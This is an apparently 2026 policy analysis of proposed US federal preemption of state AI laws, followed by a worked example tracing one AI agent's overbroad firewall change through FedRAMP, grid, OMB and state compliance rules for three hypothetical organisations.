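The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call reports that states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Samp, Tobey and colleagues write in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the draft would also exempt generally applicable laws.

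Accounts differ on whether the draft would displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Samp and colleagues think it could, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not. Samp and colleagues are probably right, because a law that makes developers of the largest models publish how they test for catastrophic risk is most naturally described as regulating development, although a state could argue that it regulates only disclosure.

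The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. Under section 9 of the bill, published as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks;
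- reports to government about safety incidents.

Section 9 would also let states keep generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI. States could keep deployer rules only if those rules don't impose substantive duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

The bill doesn't define "new." The word could mean duties that a state adds after the bill becomes law, in which case California's SB 53 would survive, or any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports the broader reading because it lists the three existing state laws as targets. A court may give the summary some weight, but it will start with the bill's text.

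Section 9 also defines "developer" more broadly than the rest of the bill does. It covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, and exempts only an entity that is "solely a deployer". A water company that trains a small model to forecast demand would be a developer, even though the training uses far fewer than the 10^26 operations that trigger the bill's duties. This matters most for incident reporting, because one part of that definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring a catastrophic risk. If a state ordered companies that build their own models to report failures, the water company could argue that section 9 blocks the order. State legislators who want their rules to last should therefore address them to operators. A duty on everyone who operates a water plant to report serious failures, whatever the cause, would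 almost certainly survive.

Timing could cause another gap. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, but companies that were already large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If section 9 displaced SB 53 immediately, those companies might not have to publish any framework for most of that year. Users of their models would then lose documents they rely on for their own assessments.

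Trahan's revision of 19 November instead proposes floor preemption, which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal bill does and leave stronger ones in place. The SAFE AI Act would also preserve stronger state laws.

Even if federal law sets only a minimum standard, someone must decide whether a state's law is stronger. Suppose the federal rule gives developers 72 hours to report any loss of control, and a state gives them 24 hours but only if someone dies. The state's deadline is stricter, but it covers fewer incidents. It makes sense to compare each duty separately, so that developers report incidents involving a death within 24 hours and all others within 72. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, the state might lose its faster deadline. Developers need the final text to specify which comparison applies.

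The table shows what would happen to some of the state and city duties.

| Duty | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Floor proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado deployers' notices, explanations and human review | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| California businesses' risk assessments for significant decisions | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| New York City employers' bias audits | Survives | Survives | Survives |
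| Montana infrastructure operators' AI risk policies | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado developers' documentation for deployers | Uncertain; a developer could call it regulation of development | Probably survives, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk | Probably survives |
| State frontier laws' frameworks and incident reports | Probably displaced for three years | Displaced, if courts accept the sponsors' reading | Survive where stronger than the federal rule |

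The first four rows are the most useful for planning. The 2025 moratorium would have covered many rules on how people use AI, but none of the published 2026 texts in the table would release a deployer from these duties. Preemption displaces only state and local law, so it does not affect federal requirements such as CIP-010, FedRAMP and M-25-21.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a duty of care for developers of the most capable models. The draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, but it is unclear which ones because the text has not been published.

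### One national rule or many state rules?

The usual argument for a single federal rule is the cost of following fifty different state rules. President Trump has called for "one Federal Standard", and Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have backed a moratorium. S&P Global (2025) cites an estimate that a ten-year moratorium would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The estimate comes from CCIA, the technology trade association, whose members want the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, quotes Club for Growth, a conservative group, as saying that states like California and Colorado shouldn't "regulate AI to death".

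The argument for preemption is strongest for rules on training frontier models, since a developer releases the same model in every state and can't easily build a separate one for Illinois. Even there, the existing burden looks modest, because New York's law is close to California's and a developer that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the other. Laws that states haven't passed yet are a better reason for preemption.

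It is much weaker for deployers. Employers and lenders already follow different state laws on wages, insurance and consumer credit, and states have traditionally regulated decisions about local people.

Supporters of state authority point out that Congress has put little in place of the state laws it would remove. On 16 June 2026, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to drop preemption from the Great American AI Act. They warned that a freeze would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Office of Sen. Ed Markey (2025) had argued similarly against the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill, and listed the electricity grid among the things states need to be able to protect. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington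 Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Some people want federal safety rules but object to overriding state laws to get them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but still thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge had similar concerns but now supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill's sponsors narrowed its preemption clause to catastrophic risk, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

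Congress seems to have a good reason to remove a state duty only when a federal duty covering the same risk is already in force. Most state duties on deployers cover risks on which Congress has not acted.

### Congress after January

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), a Lawfare article of 7 December, says Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. It predicts that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

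The present Congress has little time left. Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the election. The most likely surprise before January is a preemption clause in a must-pass bill, such as the defence bill or a spending package, because supporters of preemption have tried this before. A company should search the final text of these bills for "State or political subdivision", a phrase that preemption clauses typically contain.

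A broad ban on state laws will have a hard time passing in a Democratic Congress next year. But a bill that protects stronger state laws needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and Trump has spent a year attacking those laws. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so each side can block the other's preferred version. They might still agree on a narrow bill for frontier developers, particularly after the Hugging Face breach, with a preemption clause somewhere between section 9 and Trahan's floor. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Trahan has since moved her proposal considerably closer to that framework.

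Deployers should plan for state duties to last through 2027. A court could still block one of them with little warning, but that wouldn't remove the others.

### What to build now, and what can wait

The safest controls to build are those that no preemption clause covers and that a company would want even without AI laws. For an agent that changes infrastructure, these are an inventory, narrow permissions, saved plans, human approval of changes that staff can't reverse, logs and tested backups. Federal security controls, grid standards or customers' contracts already require many of them, and a company would need them anyway to restore a deleted database and explain the loss to its insurer.

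| What to build | When | Risk of building early | Risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory, permissions, approvals, logs and backups | Now | Some rework if NIST later sets a format | An outage that the company can't stop, reverse or explain |
| Colorado notices, explanations and human review | Now, for 1 January 2027 | Changes when the final rules appear; wasted work if a court blocks the act | Violations from the first refusal |
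| California risk assessments | On California's timetable, and before any new activity | Little, because the same study helps with other reviews | Rushed assessments that an executive must attest to under penalty of perjury |
| State frontier frameworks and incident reporting, for developers | Now in California; by 1 January 2027 in New York | Overlap with a later federal framework | Penalties under a law that Congress may never displace |
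| Contract with an IVO | Only if Congress requires it | Fees for an assessment against criteria that may change | A queue for scarce assessors |
| Federal incident-report forms | Only if Congress requires them | Work on definitions that may not survive | Little, if the company already collects the facts |

Delaying work on the Colorado duties in case federal law overrides them can risk penalties much larger than the savings. Suppose a lender needs $80,000 to build the notices and expects to refuse 200 Colorado applicants before it could catch up. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the act never takes effect. Waiting saves the $80,000 only in that case, so the average saving is $20,000. If the act does take effect and each missing explanation counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is 200 × $20,000, or $4 million. Given the 75% chance that the act applies, waiting saves money on average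 only if the chance of then receiving the full penalty is below about 0.7%. If a realistic penalty is a tenth of the maximum, the break-even chance rises to about 7%.

These figures are invented, and enforcement may well be light because the state has a small budget for it. But a lender that deliberately waits also risks losing its best protection, Colorado's 60-day grace period, which doesn't cover knowing violations. An email that reads "let's hold off until the lawsuit is over" would be good evidence that the lender knew.

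Companies can limit the harm from guessing wrong about which laws will survive by keeping their records separate from the forms each law requires. The records should hold facts that many laws require, such as which model version was live, what it produced, who approved the result and when. Software can then use the same records to fill in the explanation Colorado requires or a federal report. If a court blocks a law, the company stops sending that form but keeps the records, which it may still need for a discrimination claim or an outage investigation.

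A clause in a vendor contract that promises "all documents required by SB 53" could become worthless if Congress overrides SB 53. A buyer should instead list what it needs in the contract, including the model's intended uses, its test results and prompt notice of incidents, so that the vendor still owes them if the statute no longer applies.

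## A worked example: one agent's change taken through the rules

Suppose an AI agent has to connect a new reporting tool to a database. A firewall rule allows only the application's servers to reach the database, so the agent writes a change that also allows the network where the reporting tool runs. The tool uses one address on that network, but the change allows all 256. If the change goes live, up to 255 other machines can try to log in to the database.

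Three imaginary organisations get this edit from the same agent, which runs on a model they buy from an outside developer:

- An online retailer keeps its customers' orders and addresses in the database.
- A contractor hosts a campsite booking site for a federal agency, and the database holds visitors' names, addresses and bookings. The contractor has a Class C FedRAMP certification on the older Rev5 route.
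- A regional electricity utility, owned by private investors, uses the database in its control centre, where operators rely on its readings from substations. The control centre counts as high-impact under the grid security standards.

### The five questions

| Question | Retailer | Contractor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system help decide about a person? | No | No | No |
| Is the user a government body or its contractor? | No | Yes | No |
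| Is an agent acting on a network? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the organisation train frontier models? | No | No | No |
| Does the system control critical infrastructure or a regulated computer system? | No | Yes, a regulated system | Yes, critical infrastructure |

A city-owned utility would also answer yes to the second question. It still wouldn't be subject to M-25-21, the White House budget office's memo on AI, which binds only federal agencies.

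### Which rules apply to the edit

In this table, "arguable" means that a lawyer could reasonably read the text either way.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it apply to the edit? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint government guidance on agents | Voluntary | Covers all three, binds none | Agent's identity, registry entry, logs |
| NIST change controls, through FedRAMP | In force | Contractor | Impact analysis, approval, test, record |
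| FedRAMP change notification | Optional on the Rev5 route until 1 January 2027 | Contractor; the need for a notice is arguable | Record of the change's category, perhaps a notice |
| M-25-21 | In force for federal agencies | Contractor's agency; arguable | If high-impact, an impact assessment and a signature accepting the risk |
| CIP-010, the grid standard on system changes | Version 4 in force; version 5 optional until 1 July 2028 | Utility; arguable under version 4 | Authorisation, test, check of security controls |
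| Montana SB 212 | In force | Utility, if it is in Montana; arguable | Risk management policy |
| California risk assessments | In force | Retailer, if the edit materially changes processing that needs an assessment; arguable | Updated assessment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | No | None |
| State laws on frontier developers | California's in force; New York's from 1 January 2027; Illinois's enacted | No | None |
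| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill | Contractor, on new contracts | Inventory, log, power to revoke access |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Bills | No | None |

No AI rule in the table requires the retailer to preview, approve or log the edit. If someone steals customers' records through the opening, general data security laws will still apply, and the retailer will need to explain how the opening got there, so it would do well to keep a shorter version of the contractor's file.

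Whether CIP-010 covers the agent's edit depends on which version the utility uses. Version 4 covers departures from a recorded baseline, which includes open network ports. The edit lets more machines use a port that was already open, so the utility could argue that the baseline hasn't changed. An auditor could answer that the port is now open to machines that couldn't reach it before. Version 5 removes most of the doubt because it covers changes to how a security control behaves, and a firewall that admits 256 more addresses clearly behaves differently. A utility still on version 4 should treat the edit as covered, since authorising and testing one firewall rule takes little work.

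The utility could follow a stricter model from NIST's catalogue. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, NIST's recommended controls for high-impact operational technology include a tool that blocks a change until the approvals arrive. CIP-010 doesn't expressly require such a tool, but the tool would hold back the agent's edit even if everyone in the control room were busy.

### The contractor's evidence file

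The contractor first needs to establish which FedRAMP process it is using. In February, FedRAMP (2026) hoped that most Rev5 providers would adopt notification by the end of the year, but a contractor that hasn't switched may still need approval for a change that another contractor could simply make. This one has switched, and its file looks like this:

| Item | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Inventory entry | The agent's identity and operator; the model's supplier, name and exact version; permission to read and write firewall rules, but not to read the database |
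| 2. Impact analysis | The first plan admitted 256 addresses, including 40 staff laptops; the tool needs one, so the revised plan admits one |
| 3. Risk tier | A person must approve; FedRAMP category "adaptive"; the agency's written view that the use is not high-impact |
| 4. Approval | D. Marsh, network security manager, approved the revised plan at 10:42; the plan's fingerprint |
| 5. Log entries | The request, both plans, the approval, the credential used, and the result as the firewall reported it |
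| 6. Test result | On a copy of the system, the tool connected and a laptop on the same network could not; the same on the live system at 11:05 |
| 7. Plan for reversal | Remove the address and close any open connections; the on-call engineer can do both without the agent |

The inventory entry shows why it is little reassurance that the agent can't read the bookings database, because the agent can still let in machines that might read it.

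The agent can draft the impact analysis, but it's arguable whether that draft is enough. The control, CM-4, requires only that the organisation analyse changes beforehand. The accompanying guidance, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, calls for "organizational personnel" with the necessary skills to do the work. The contractor could argue that guidance isn't a requirement, and an assessor could argue that an agent's opinion of its own edit isn't an adequate analysis. It is safer for an engineer to check the draft against something the agent didn't supply, such as the list of machines on the reporting network, which is how this contractor found the 40 laptops.

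The security rating an agency gives a system affects which of these controls apply. The Department of Education (2025), for example, applies CM-4 at every level but applies CM-3, the control on approvals, only to moderate and high systems. An agency that follows this pattern must analyse changes to a low-rated system, but CM-3 wouldn't require anyone to approve them.

Choosing the risk tier takes the most legal judgement. If the contractor connects a new tool every week, the edit is a routine firewall update and needs no notice. If only the booking site has ever had access to the database, the edit is adaptive, and the contractor must notify the agency afterwards. For a contractor that connects a tool twice a year, either reading is reasonable. The contractor can't avoid the question by sending a notice for every change, because FedRAMP advises providers not to send formal notices for routine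 ones.

Even for a routine change, the contractor should record why it chose that category. The current rules require this record, but FedRAMP's 2025 definitions excluded routine changes from significant changes, so a contractor with an old procedure manual might not keep one. An October 2026 FedRAMP update links this evaluation to CM-4, so it makes sense to keep the category and the impact analysis together.

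The first question under M-25-21 is whether it covers the agent. The memo, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applies to AI developed, used or acquired "by or on behalf of" an agency. The agent is changing the agency's booking system, which suggests that the contractor uses it on the agency's behalf. But the agency bought hosting, not AI, and the contractor itself chose to use the agent. OMB's companion memo on purchasing excludes AI that a contractor uses at its own option, which supports reading M-25-21 as not covering the agent.

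If the memo applies, the second question is whether the use is high-impact. Campsite bookings aren't a critical government service, but the definition also covers significant effects on a person's privacy. An agent that decides which machines can reach visitors' home addresses could have such an effect. The agency could argue that a login still protects the data and that exposing it is a risk of the edit, not its purpose. But the use is probably high-impact if the agent can open the database without a person's approval, by the same reasoning as for an agent that could take down a benefits website. This contractor blocks unapproved edits, so the agency can more easily defend its view that the use is not high-impact.

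The memo binds the agency, so the contractor shouldn't answer either question alone. It should ask the agency for a written answer before the agent starts work and put a copy in the file. If the agency decides that the use is high-impact, it needs one assessment of the agent, not one for each edit. It must reassess the agent after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Admitting one address wouldn't qualify, but giving the agent permission to read the database probably would. FedRAMP certification can't replace this assessment, because OMB treats accepting AI risk and authorising an information system as separate processes.

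The approval must identify the revised plan by its fingerprint. Both plans are for the same request, so an approval recorded only as "request approved" could later appear to cover all 256 addresses. Marsh also shouldn't be able to edit the agent's instructions.

How long to keep the log depends partly on the contract. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the Archives sees no "one size fits all" approach to deciding what agencies must preserve. FedRAMP requires providers to keep 12 months of change notices available, but the contract should name a period for the whole file. Three years would be sensible, because an intruder may use an opening long after the agent made it.

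The second half of the test, with a laptop, matters more than the first because it would have revealed the mistake in the agent's original plan. Under that plan, the reporting tool would have connected, so a test that checked only the tool would have passed. CM-3's add-on for testing requires the contractor to test before finalising the change, so the 11:05 check on the live system is an extra precaution.

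The file should clearly record the limits of reversing the edit. Removing an address stops new connections, but some firewalls leave existing ones open until someone closes them, and neither step recovers data already copied. The contractor should therefore treat any edit that widens access to personal data as irreversible, even though an engineer can undo the rule itself in seconds.

The contractor can't yet follow a NIST standard written for agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) still listed its overlays for agents as proposed and included an outline only for predictive AI. The project's title has changed because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so it helps to search for new federal guidance under both terms.

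Storing the file as structured data is also worthwhile. FedRAMP requires notices and the related audit records in both JSON, which software can read, and a form that people can read. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. The contractor will then have to move to the newer 20x route, and structured records will be easier to carry over than scanned approval forms.

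### How much reviewing this takes

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent proposes 400 changes a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, each day. That would require four full-time reviewers working a little overtime, without allowing for leave.

If software picks out the riskiest tenth of the changes and a person reviews only those 40, review time falls to 200 minutes, or about 3.3 hours. The other 360 changes go live without human review, including any risky ones the software missed.

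Suppose the sorting software rates any edit that admits only one new network as low-risk, no matter how many addresses the network has. The agent's first plan would then have gone live without anyone reading it, and so would every similar edit until somebody noticed the flaw.

A reviewer can look for such flaws by checking a random tenth of the low-risk changes after they go live. Checking these 36 changes a day adds three hours of work and brings the daily total to 6.3 hours, still less than one full-time job. The table shows the chance that the sample includes at least one missorted change.

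| Missorted changes a day | Within one day | Within five days | Within 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 4 | 35% | 88% | More than 99% |

These chances assume that the reviewer recognises the problem when they see it. If the reviewer catches even one missorted change, staff can correct the sorting software and search the log for every other edit with the same flaw. But a clean sample doesn't prove that the sorting works. If the software missorted 28 changes over 20 working days, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of them.

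Sampling can therefore find a flaw that keeps producing errors, but it is unlikely to prevent a single disaster. If the software missorts one change in a year, the sample has a 10% chance of including it, and the change is already live by the time anyone reviews it. Changes that nobody can fully reverse should go to a person, whatever score the software gives them.

Suppose reviewers cost $80 an hour and work 250 days a year. Sorting and sampling takes 27 fewer hours a day than reviewing everything, which saves $540,000 a year. A missorted edit that led to a $2.7 million breach would cancel five years of savings. But full review might not have prevented the breach, since people who approve hundreds of changes a day miss many of the dangerous ones. A contractor could reasonably use part of the savings to give each of the 40 risky changes ten minutes of review instead of five.

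The federal controls don't clearly require this kind of sampling. CM-3 calls in general terms for monitoring controlled changes. An optional add-on calls for periodic reviews to find unauthorised changes, but CSF Tools lists it in none of NIST's recommended sets of controls. Even the add-on might not cover an edit wrongly sorted as low-risk, because the contractor authorised low-risk changes in advance. The contractor would have to add sampling to its own procedures.

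### If the database feeds loan decisions

Suppose the retailer offers store credit in Colorado, and a scoring system reads customers' payment histories from the same database. The retailer would now answer yes to the first sorting question. From 1 January 2027, it would have to tell Colorado applicants that it uses the scoring system. It would also have to give applicants it refuses an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

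These duties come from the scoring system. The firewall edit still creates none of its own, because the agent isn't judging anyone.

The rules are harder to apply if the agent mistakenly replaces the list of permitted addresses instead of adding to it. The scoring system then loses access to recent payments, treats good customers as having no history, and refuses credit to 60 of them. The retailer might argue that the Colorado act doesn't apply, because it excludes "activities relating to" technologies for system reliability. The better reading is that the exclusion covers the agent's maintenance work but not the 60 refusals, which are still decisions about credit. No court has ruled on the point, so either reading is arguable.

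The retailer would also struggle to explain the refusals without its change log. The scoring system would give "insufficient payment history" as the reason, which is what it calculated but not what really happened. A reviewer who looked at the original payment records, as the act requires, would probably find the error. Under the act, a deployer's records "may include" changelogs, and the retailer could claim that this covers only the scoring system's own. It should keep the firewall log too, which would help it find the other 59 people.

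If the contractor's database were used for federal loan decisions instead, M-25-21 would presume that AI used to decide those loans is high-impact. That presumption may or may not cover an agent that only maintains the firewall. But if the agent could stop people from applying, the agency should treat use of the agent as high-impact.

### If the edit cuts off power

Suppose the same mistake happens at the utility. The control-room software loses its readings from a substation, an operator acts on old data, and 20,000 homes lose power for six hours.

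CIP-010 already requires the utility to authorise and test the change, so the outage adds only reporting duties. The utility may have to report a grid disturbance, and it should also treat the outage as a possible cyber incident until it can use the logs to rule out an attack.

Once the final rule under the federal law on reporting cyber incidents applies, whether the utility had to report the outage would depend largely on whether the agent was authorized to make the edit. The agent had a valid credential, but if the utility's written limits forbade it to remove an address, a lawyer could argue either way. A technical block on such edits would make the utility's records much clearer and would probably have prevented the outage.

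Montana requires a risk management policy when an AI system "controls" a critical infrastructure facility. The outage would also make it harder for the utility to avoid this duty by arguing that an agent that edits firewalls doesn't control the facility.

None of this would require the utility to write an AI impact assessment, though a federal agency that runs part of the grid might need one under M-25-21.

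### If the retailer trains its own frontier model

Finally, suppose the retailer spends $300 million to build, for its own use, a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. The retailer has annual sales of $2 billion and has never sold any AI.

The company would still be a large frontier developer in California, because SB 53 counts all its revenue, including revenue from selling shoes. It would need to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents under that law, and would have to check how the New York and Illinois laws apply to it.

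The retailer would face lighter requirements under the federal bills. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because its spending on AI is below $1 billion. It would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a yearly audit. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it, because the retailer earns nothing from the model.

The firewall edit still creates no new duty if the database holds only customers' orders. If it holds the model's weights, the edit could break SB 53, because the retailer must keep the promises in its framework about protecting the weights. If the retailer promised that "only the 12 named engineers can reach the weights", it would clearly be in breach once the edit let 255 other machines connect and any of them could open the files. If it promised only "appropriate access controls", lawyers could argue either way, particularly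 if a password still protected the files.

California would probably not require the retailer to report the opening if nobody was hurt. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if someone stole the weights, but only if the Commerce Department had designated the retailer. To know whether the weights were stolen, the retailer would need a record of every machine that connected while the rule was open, which a log of the agent's own actions wouldn't contain.
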